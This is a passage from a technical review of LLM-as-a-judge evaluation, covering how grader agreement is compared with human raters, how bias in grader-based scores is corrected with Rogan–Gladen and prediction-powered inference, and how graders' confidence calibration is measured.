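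The study's other main result is that graders' rankings change between benchmarks. This result does not depend on exact match, because the researchers ranked the graders by kappa. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the maximum as 14. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the top three on all three benchmarks.

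Some of this movement is probably noise. On MT-Bench, the kappas of the graders ranked 5th to 17th are all within 0.035 of one another, and each would have a standard error of about 0.015 even if the pairs were independent. Llama's fall is too large to be noise. Its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.05, compared with about 0.60 for the middle grader.

The benchmarks also measure different abilities. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, agreed with people's preferences about equally well on MT-Bench, with kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognise a correct answer, their scores rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61. A published kappa for choosing between chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model will recognise an excessive dose.

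### Comparing the grader with human raters

As the previous section noted, a grader's kappa is hard to judge without the humans' agreement with one another.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. To validate their grader, Claude Opus 4.6, they had six people label 90 responses, two per response. Kappa was 0.71 between the grader and the people, and 0.76 among the people themselves. With only 90 responses, this difference is well within the margin of error.

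Agreement also varies widely between criteria, which the overall figures don't show. In a further study of 180 responses, 20 for each of nine criteria, the grader's kappa was 0.65 overall and the humans' was 0.73. On flattery, the grader's was 0.44 and the humans' was 0.76. The grader did better than the humans on expressions of emotion, at 0.84 against 0.68. Twenty responses are too few to settle the comparison for any one criterion, but the flattery result would justify a larger check before anyone relied on those grades.

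Comparing a grader's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with one another needs care, because researchers often calculate the two figures differently. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a chatbot's advertising affects people's opinion of it. Participants used chatbots to copy an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results, and three people scored 54 submissions from each task with the same rubric. Averaged over the tasks, the grader's rank correlation with the humans was 0.301, and the humans' correlation with one another was 0.298.

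The researchers took this to mean that the grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. However, they compared the grader with the average of three raters, but compared the humans with each other in pairs. An average is easier to agree with because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If every pair of raters correlates at $r$, one more rater of the same quality should correlate with the average of $k$ raters at

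$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

The last column of the table uses this formula, with $k = 3$, to estimate how well another human would have done on the grader's test.

| Task | Two humans | Grader and the average of three humans | Estimate for another human and the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Message to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
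| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

On this estimate, the grader did at least as well as a person on the images but only about half as well on the messages and acronyms. With 54 submissions per task, a correlation below about 0.27 can't be distinguished from zero, so there is little evidence that the grader could judge either of those at all.

Majority labels make a grader look better in the same way. Suppose the grader and three pharmacists each mislabel a random 10% of responses. The grader will agree with any one pharmacist on 82% of responses but with the majority of the three on 88%. The *SciIntBench* comparison described in the previous section has this flaw because it measured the grader's agreement with consensus labels but the annotators' agreement with one another.

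Morabito and colleagues call human agreement the practical ceiling for a grader on subjective rubrics. It is a useful reference point, but a grader can exceed it. Two pharmacists who each make random errors on 10% of responses agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whereas a grader that made no errors would agree with each of them 90% of the time. A grader can also exceed human agreement when people disagree for good reasons. If 60% of pharmacists consider an answer a violation, two picked at random will agree about it 52% of the time, but a grader that chooses the majority label will agree with 60% of them.

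In Han and colleagues' study, the human experts agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801, and five LLM graders scored slightly higher, up to 0.813. The researchers call four of these graders "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than people or oversimplify difficult cases. Finding out would require reading the answers on which the graders and the experts disagreed, because agreement figures alone can't distinguish the two.

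A grader can agree with humans as often as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of mistakes. Two pharmacists might disagree on 13% of responses, all of them borderline remarks such as "some people find that a second tablet helps". A grader might also disagree with them on 13% of responses, but because it flags plain warnings against an overdose, which no pharmacist would do.

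A fairer comparison gives the grader and a human the same job. With three pharmacists, the evaluator leaves out each one in turn and checks whether the grader or that pharmacist agrees better with the other two. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, turns this comparison into a statistical test. It makes a small allowance for the grader being cheaper than a person, and the grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people it might replace.

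Automated essay scoring, which faced this problem long before LLMs, has simpler acceptance rules. The rules Williamson and colleagues published in 2012 include two on agreement: weighted kappa between machine and human scores must be at least 0.70, and machine–human agreement must be no more than 0.10 below human–human agreement. Weighted and plain kappa are the same when there are only two labels, so these rules can also be applied to *EUDAIMONIA*. Its grader passes both in the study of 90 responses. In the study of 180, it stays within 0.10 of human–human agreement, but its kappa of 0.65 is too low. The second rule alone would be too weak for tasks on which people barely agree. For example, the acronym grader's correlation was close to zero, yet it was only 0.07 below that of two humans.

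### Single responses and model averages

A grader that is unreliable on single responses can still compare models well, because random errors tend to cancel out when many grades are averaged. Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Three LLM graders rated every response on five traits, such as caution and wordiness, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

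The human raters agreed only modestly about single responses. Their intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters, was between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the trait. Contreras then averaged the human ratings for each model, typically about 37 per trait. He estimated the reliability of these averages by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing the halves. Reliability was 0.31 to 0.62, higher than for single responses but still well below 1. Across the 25 models, the correlation between the human and grader averages was 0.51 on average.

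Noise in the human averages limits how high that correlation can go. Even a perfect grader would be expected to correlate with them at only about the square root of their reliability. For caution, the reliability is 0.62, which puts the limit at about 0.79, and the graders reached 0.63. For deference, meaning how far a model sticks to its instructions and withholds its own opinion, the reliability is 0.31, which puts the limit at about 0.56, and the graders reached 0.25. With 25 models these estimates are rough, and the interval for deference includes zero.

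The contrast is sharper in *EUDAIMONIA*, which has far more grades per model. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade the same set of nearly 90,000 verdicts, about 3,100 for each model or model setting. Pairs of graders agreed on single verdicts with kappas of only 0.49 to 0.72, but any two graders' rankings of the models by violation rate correlated at 0.96 or more.

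The violation rates still depended on the grader. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude Opus 4.6 on every model, by 2 to 13 points. Two models can also switch order even when the rank correlation is high. With Claude as the grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a violation rate of 33.1% and GPT-4o had 40.2%. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the rates were 44.9% and 44.3%, so Gemini went from about seven points lower than GPT-4o to slightly higher. Comparing graders with each other doesn't show whether people would rank the models the same way.

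The medical grader is an example of how averaging over many responses can rank chatbots correctly even when single flags are unreliable. Suppose chatbot A breaks the dose rule in 20% of its responses and chatbot B in 10%. Given the sensitivity and specificity measured on the 200 responses, the grader will flag about 25% of A's responses and 18% of B's. More than a third of A's flags and more than half of B's will be wrong, so no one should act on a single flag without checking it. But with 1,000 responses from each chatbot, the grader will almost certainly put them in the right order. The flag rates still overstate the violation rates and need correcting before anyone reports them.

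This works only if the grader makes errors at similar rates on both chatbots. Suppose B often warns users against overdoses, and the grader mistakes so many of these warnings for violations that its specificity on B falls from 0.89 to 0.80. It will then flag 26% of B's responses and rank the safer chatbot as more dangerous. Grading more responses would make that wrong ranking look more certain. To rule this out, the evaluator needs human labels for both chatbots and must calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

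## How do a grader's errors distort a reported score, and can they be corrected?

Suppose the developers retrain the chatbot that produced the 200 responses in the check, and the grader flags 360 of 2,000 responses from the new version. A report that "18% of responses break the dose rule" would probably be wrong, because the grader's misses and false alarms would cancel out only by coincidence. On the 200 responses, the grader had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88.75% (142 of 160).

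### From the true rate to the raw score

Let $\theta$ be the true share of violations, $q_1$ the grader's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The grader flags the violations that it catches, which make up $\theta q_1$ of all responses, and the harmless responses that it mistakes for violations, which make up $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$. The expected raw score is therefore

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

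Subtracting $\theta$ gives the bias, which is the share of false alarms minus the share of misses:

$$p - \theta = (1-\theta)(1-q_0) - \theta(1-q_1)$$

When violations are rare, there are many harmless responses to mistake and few violations to miss, so the raw score is too high. When violations are common, the misses outnumber the false alarms and the raw score is too low. The bias is zero only at

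$$\theta = \frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)}$$

For the medical grader this is 0.1125 / 0.3125, or 36%.

| True violation rate | Expected raw score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3% | +11.3 points |
| 10% | 18.1% | +8.1 points |
| 20% | 25.0% | +5.0 points |
| 36% | 36.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 45.6% | −4.4 points |
| 80% | 66.3% | −13.8 points |

Grader errors also shrink differences in the raw score. Halving the true violation rate from 20% to 10% lowers the raw score by only 6.9 points, because each one-point change in the true rate moves the raw score by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ points, here 0.6875. This quantity, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmless responses as often as violations.

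Grading more responses does not remove the bias. For 360 flags in 2,000 responses, the usual 95% interval is 16.3% to 19.7%. With 20,000 responses, the interval would be narrower but still centered on a biased rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 at 21 true rates. At all but a few of those rates, the interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate.

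### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the first equation for $\theta$ turns a raw score back into an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM graders. For the medical chatbot it gives

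$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.18 - 0.1125}{0.80 - 0.1125} = \frac{0.0675}{0.6875} = 9.8\%$$

The numerator removes the false alarms that the grader would raise if every response were harmless. Dividing by the denominator, $J$, undoes the shrinkage. The operator gets a corrected rate but can't tell from it which of the 360 flags are wrong.

The formula can return impossible values. If the grader had flagged 10% of the new responses, less than its false alarm rate of 11.25%, the corrected rate would be −1.8%. A slightly negative result may be sampling noise around a true rate near zero, but a strongly negative one suggests the grader's specificity has changed since calibration.

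An interval for the corrected rate has to allow for error in three estimates: the raw score from $n$ graded responses, the specificity from $m_0$ harmless calibration responses, and the sensitivity from $m_1$ violations. The approximate variance is

$$\frac{1}{(\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

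| Source of error | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, from 2,000 new responses | 0.000074 | 12% |
| Specificity, from 160 harmless responses | 0.000508 | 82% |
| Sensitivity, from 40 violations | 0.000039 | 6% |

The standard error is 3.6 points, so a simple 95% interval runs from about 3% to 17%. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating specificity on 160 responses. The corrected rate would be 1.6% if the true specificity were 83%, and 15% if it were 93%. Both specificities are consistent with 142 correct out of 160.

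Grading ten times as many responses would narrow the interval only from ±7.1 points to ±6.7, while labeling another 160 harmless responses would narrow it to ±5.5. The grader's sensitivity matters less when violations are rare, as they are here.

Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval that works better with small calibration sets. Its calculation adds one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, makes a similar adjustment to the raw score, and shifts the centre slightly. For the medical data, the interval runs from 1.9% to 16.7%. They also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two true classes. With 200 labels, the rule gives about 155 harmless responses and 45 violations, close to the split in the random sample. An even split would have widened the simple interval to ±8.6 points.

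Evaluators also need to state what the interval refers to. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The medical interval is for accuracy on the wider population, since its calculation treats the 2,000 responses as a sample. An evaluator interested only in those 2,000 responses could drop part of the raw-score term, but the two calibration terms would remain.

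Lee and colleagues tested their method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated the win rates of six chatbots with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, using a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for every chatbot, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish chatbots of similar quality.

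The same correction extends to severity scores. A table showing how often the grader gives each score to responses of each true severity replaces sensitivity and specificity, and the correction inverts that table as a matrix. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, a grader that avoided extreme scores rated 312 of 1,000 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250. The corrected estimate was 265, but its standard error was about five times that of the raw count because the researchers had to estimate six categories from 200 labels.

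### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the raw score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the grader overcounts on the calibration set and subtracts that amount:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of calibration responses, $\hat Y_j$ is 1 if the grader flagged response $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the pharmacists called it a violation. The grader flagged 25% of the 200 responses and the pharmacists flagged 20%, so the grader overcounted by 5 percentage points. Subtracting those 5 points from 18% gives a corrected rate of 13%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 18%.

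Rogan–Gladen gave 9.8% from the same data. The two methods differ because violations were more common in the calibration set than they seem to be in the new data. At the calibration set's true rate of 20%, the grader overcounts by 5 points. At 9.8%, it overcounts by 8.2 points because there are more harmless responses to flag by mistake and fewer violations to miss. PPI subtracts the same 5 points from the new score, while Rogan–Gladen keeps the two error rates and recalculates the overcount.

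A refinement called PPI++ starts from the pharmacists' rate on the calibration set, $\bar Y$, and adjusts it by part of the change in the flag rate:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

The evaluator chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula is ordinary PPI. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that $\lambda = 1/J$ turns it into Rogan–Gladen, so the methods differ only in how much their estimates change when the grader flags fewer responses than before.

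| Method | $\lambda$ | Estimate | Simple 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration labels alone | 0 | 20.0% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| PPI++ | 0.53 | 16.3% | 11.9% to 20.7% |
| PPI | 1 | 13.0% | 7.8% to 18.2% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.45 | 9.8% | 2.7% to 16.9% |

Each interval in this table is valid only under its method's assumption, so the fact that PPI++ has the narrowest one is no reason to choose it.

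### Which assumption holds?

PPI and PPI++ assume that the calibration responses are a random sample from the same population as the responses being graded. If they are, the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, because the calibration set provides a direct estimate of the grader's average error.

Rogan–Gladen allows the violation rate to differ between the calibration and test data but assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues simulate test data with a true rate of 50% and vary the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. PPI is biased whenever the two rates differ, but Rogan–Gladen isn't. Because the simulation holds the grader's error rates fixed, it can't show how often they stay fixed in practice. Neither can the Chatbot Arena test, because its random splits drew the calibration and test data from the same distribution.

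If the medical chatbot's 200 and 2,000 responses came from one population, flag rates as far apart as 25% and 18% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so PPI's assumption of a single population looks doubtful. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice if the grader's error rates have not changed, but retraining the chatbot could have changed them too. For example, if the chatbot now issues more warnings about overdoses, the grader has more chances to mistake a warning for a recommendation.

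PPI is the more precise method when its assumption holds. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with a randomly drawn calibration set and large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that does better than chance. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ reaches the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve. Rogan–Gladen's disadvantage grows as the grader gets worse, because it divides by $J$. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

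The surest way to satisfy PPI's assumption is to label a random sample of the new responses. Suppose the pharmacists label 200 of them, the true violation rate is 9.8%, and the grader's error rates have not changed.

| Use of 200 labels from the new responses | Expected 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists' labels alone | ±4.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 points |
| PPI | ±5.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.0 points |

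The pharmacists' labels alone give a more precise estimate than PPI or Rogan–Gladen, and adding the grader's 2,000 verdicts helps only a little even with PPI++. So if the evaluator can get fresh labels, correcting the raw score with old labels is a poor plan. Rogan–Gladen is useful mainly when fresh labels are unavailable and there is good reason to think the error rates have stayed the same.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using human labels alone, assuming unlimited graded responses and the same number of human labels for either method. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the grader to help, and at 85% it helps only when the true rate is near 50%. At 90%, it helps for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval,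 an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Chen and colleagues' own test on human preferences raises a similar doubt about PPI++. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots on 414 to 494 pairs of answers each, used human labels for a random tenth of the pairs, and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the grader. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were almost uninformative, at 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. But by the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The graders' verdicts, with an estimated $J$ of 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added nothing useful.

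All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the pharmacists mislabel responses, for example because they saw the grader's verdict first, their errors carry over into the corrected score.

### Why comparing two subject models is harder

An evaluator who wants to compare two chatbots may be tempted to estimate the grader's error rates once, on the first chatbot's responses, and use them for both. With this shared calibration, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the difference simplifies to

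$$\hat\theta_B - \hat\theta_A = \frac{\hat p_B - \hat p_A}{\hat J}$$

The correction keeps the sign of the raw difference and makes the difference larger. If the grader ranks the two chatbots in the wrong order because it makes different errors on each, the correction will make the wrong order look more convincing.

In the previous section's example, chatbot B's many warnings lower the grader's specificity to 0.80, so it flags 26% of B's responses and 25% of chatbot A's, although the true rates are 10% and 20%. Applying A's error rates to both gives 20% for A and

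$$\frac{0.26 - 0.1125}{0.6875} = 21.5\%$$

for B, more than twice its true rate. With B's own specificity, the formula returns the correct 10%.

Fiedler derives the size of this error. If the evaluator corrects B's score with error rates measured on A, the result is off by

$$\frac{\theta_B\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_B)\,\Delta q_0}{J_A}$$

where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the grader's sensitivity and specificity on B minus those on A. For the medical chatbots this is 0.9 × 0.0875 / 0.6875, or 11.5 points. Since $J_A$ is in the denominator, a poor grader magnifies even a small mismatch.

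*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses grader verdicts in a test that accumulates evidence as new responses arrive. This test also requires the grader to be equally accurate on both models' answers. Checking this takes human labels for both models, so much of the labeling that shared calibration was meant to avoid has to be done anyway.

### Simulations and a case study of failed correction

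Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differ by five points. In one series, the grader's $J$ was 0.3 for the first model and rose step by step from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. The error of shared-calibration Rogan–Gladen grew with the gap between the two $J$ values. At the largest gap, it was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed fairly stable, because each model's labels captured the grader's errors on that model.

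In the case study, two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions in four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked a grader whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the reference label. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

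The table shows results with Mistral Large as the grader. Differences are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The shared correction used labels for Qwen only. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, half for each model, and the separate corrections used twice as many.

| Subject | Grader's $J$ on Gemma / Qwen | True difference | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
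|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

The results were worst in biology, where the raw scores put Gemma well behind even though it was the better model. The shared correction more than doubled the error, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19 points. Separate corrections removed this confident mistake but gave an interval from −64 to +53. A $J$ of 0.09 means that the grader accepted Gemma's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones, so its verdicts contained very little information for a correction to use.

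In biology, the PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the difference threefold. Fiedler ran PPI++ with two graders and two amounts of labelling, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value. This could be due to chance, because PPI++ relies almost entirely on the calibration labels when the grader is this poor, and Fiedler used only one random split of the questions. Repeating this with many splits would show whether the failure persists.

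In law, the raw difference between Gemma's and Qwen's accuracy was almost exactly right, but only because the grader overestimated both by about 39 percentage points. It reported 72% for Gemma and 70% for Qwen, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. An evaluator who checked only the difference would have thought the grader was working well.

The low values of $J$ may be partly due to the test's design. The grader judged whether the reasoning was sound, while the reference label recorded whether the final letter was correct. If a model reached the right letter through faulty reasoning, a grader that rejected the answer would be marked wrong. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well Mistral Large grades, but this doesn't affect the comparison of correction methods, because they all had to recover the same accuracies from the same verdicts.

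Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, $\Delta J$, with intervals. A clear difference, as in biology, is a reason to reject shared calibration. Shared calibration can still mislead when there is no clear difference. In maths, the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, but the shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence when the two were nearly tied.

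$\Delta J$ can also be zero when the shared correction is wrong, because it adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity together. If sensitivity rises by 5 points from one model to the other and specificity falls by 5, $J$ stays the same, but both changes push the corrected score upwards. In engineering, the grader's specificity was clearly lower on Gemma than on Qwen, by 16 points, while its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, but the shared correction was wrong by almost 20 points. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

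Evaluators should also keep responses to the same question together when they calculate intervals. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so the difference between their verdicts on each question usually varies less than it would if their scores were independent. Fiedler preserves these pairs with a bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, takes both models' verdicts for each, and repeats the calculation thousands of times. The bootstrap must also resample the calibration questions, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the grader's error rates.

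### Combining many graders and labelled models

Developers who regularly test new models may already have human labels for several older ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels to correct many graders at once. In the study, 14 LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then each graded all the feedback as valid or invalid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and judged 86.5% to 95.4% of each model's comments valid.

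Most graders recognised at least 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. With "valid" as the positive label, these rates give a $J$ of about 0.2, so a Rogan–Gladen correction with one grader would multiply errors about fivefold. The largest error in a raw score was 17.6 points, for Qwen Coder Plus. Voting helped, but a majority vote was sensitive to the 9.7% of verdicts missing or malformed. Its largest error was 14.8 points on the original data and 4.8 after the researchers repaired many of those verdicts. Rejecting a comment when at least four of the 14 graders did reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

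No voting rule could catch every invalid comment, because all 14 graders had accepted more than a quarter of them. A statistical correction doesn't need to identify those comments, only to estimate how many there are. Jain and colleagues start from the same equation as the medical example. If a share $g_i$ of model $i$'s comments is valid, and grader $j$ has sensitivity $v_j^+$ and specificity $v_j^-$, the expected share that the grader accepts is

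$$P_{ij} = g_i v_j^+ + (1-g_i)(1-v_j^-)$$

Fourteen models and 14 graders give 196 such equations with only 42 unknowns: one validity rate per model and two error rates per grader. A computer searches for the values that best fit the observed acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels show. Scoring a new model requires verdicts from all the graders but no new human labels.

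Without human labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points, because the equations fit almost as well if the graders are accurate and the models are very good. With one labelled model, the method roughly matched the best voting rule. With five, the reported maximum error fell to 1.2 points. AICET's project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, reports about 200 person-hours of labelling.

The regression's 1.2-point error is an average of six single errors, because calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing. The voting rule's 2.8 points is the worst of six errors, so the two figures are hard to compare. The validity rates are also close together, so predicting each model's rate as the plain average of the other five, without a grader, would give an average error of only 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, which is a real but modest gain for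 14 graders.

Jain and colleagues also assume that each grader has the same error rates on every model's comments, the assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test. The assumption may be safer for models that make similar mistakes. If a new model's bad advice was more plausible than that of the six labelled models, the graders would accept more of it, and the regression would overestimate the quality of that model's feedback.

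## Can a grader tell which of its grades are doubtful?

Correcting a score doesn't change the individual verdicts. If the grader gave a reliable confidence level for each verdict, the operator could send only the doubtful ones to a pharmacist.

So far, "calibration" has meant using human labels to estimate the grader's errors. Confidence calibration means how closely the grader's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated grader is right on about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence.

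### Measuring confidence calibration

Suppose the medical grader attaches a confidence to each of ten verdicts, and a pharmacist agrees with seven of them.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 10 points |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 30 points |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots a grader's confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of its grades that are correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated grader would have every point on the diagonal. Here the grader is underconfident at 90%, where the point lies above the diagonal, and overconfident at the other two confidence levels, where the points lie below it.

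Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts $n_b$ in each group $b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b| = 0.4(0.1) + 0.4(0.3) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.18$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2 = \frac{4(0.1^2) + 2(0.2^2) + 2(0.8^2) + 0.4^2 + 0.6^2}{10} = 0.192$$

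Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. But suppose another grader gives the same ten verdicts with 70% confidence in each. Its ECE is zero, although its confidence is useless for choosing which verdicts to check. Its Brier score is 0.21, slightly worse than the first grader's.

A third measure, AUROC, captures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first grader scores 0.79 and the second scores 0.5, the same as guessing. An operator needs a high AUROC if she wants to check the most doubtful verdicts first. If she also wants to read "90%" as a probability, she needs good calibration too.

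ECE is also unreliable in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated grader gives ten verdicts at 80% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, therefore treat the Brier score as a main result and ECE as a secondary one. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that ECE can miss a common fault in which a model's stated confidences cluster at a few values.

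### Where a confidence figure comes from

| Source | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The prompt asks for a number alongside the verdict | The number is often too high |
| Token probability | The evaluator reads the probability that the model gave to the verdict word | Some providers don't supply it |
| Spread over repeated runs | The evaluator counts how many runs give the same verdict | An error that recurs on every run looks certain |
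| Disagreement between graders | Several models grade the same response | The models may share the error |

The first two sources, stated confidence and token probability, performed poorly on older models. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested how well GPT-4-turbo predicted which chatbot answers people preferred. ECE was about 0.22 for both sources. AUROC was 0.55 for stated confidence, barely better than guessing, and 0.64 for token probability.

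*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench and included agreement over ten runs as a measure of confidence. For GPT-4o, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.45 with token probabilities and 0.47 with repeated runs, so repeating the grading did not improve calibration. The worst figures need some caution. Mistral-Nemo's ECE was 0.74, but its accuracy was only 20% on a choice between two answers, where random guessing would get 50%. The scoring probably counted more than wrong choices as errors, such as unusable outputs or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

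Newer models do better on some tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked graders for a probability for each possible verdict. GPT-6 Astra's AUROC was 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Jung and colleagues used a different benchmark, so the improvement can't be attributed to better models alone. Confident mistakes remained common. On RewardBench, 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were made with at least 90% confidence.

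Three graders did much worse when Li and colleagues asked them to find hallucinations in general responses without a reference text. They agreed with the human labels on only 54% to 56% of responses, yet their average confidence was 91% to 96%. Good results on one task are therefore weak evidence of good results on another. High accuracy doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence either. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

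If confidence is measured by agreement between repeated runs, an error that recurs every time, such as the medical grader's false flags on warnings, gets 100% confidence. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) found the same problem in question answering. Agreement between repeated answers was no better than chance at telling correct answers from confident errors where no run reached the right answer. The model's stated confidence still gave some warning of these errors.

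Changing the prompt between runs is more informative. When Li and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities, Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.905. Jung and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo five times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and averaged the results. This method, which they call Simulated Annotators, cut ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 on the chatbot preferences. However, ECE still fell to 0.113 when they gave the examples random labels, so most of the gain probably came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

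### Using the whole distribution of verdicts

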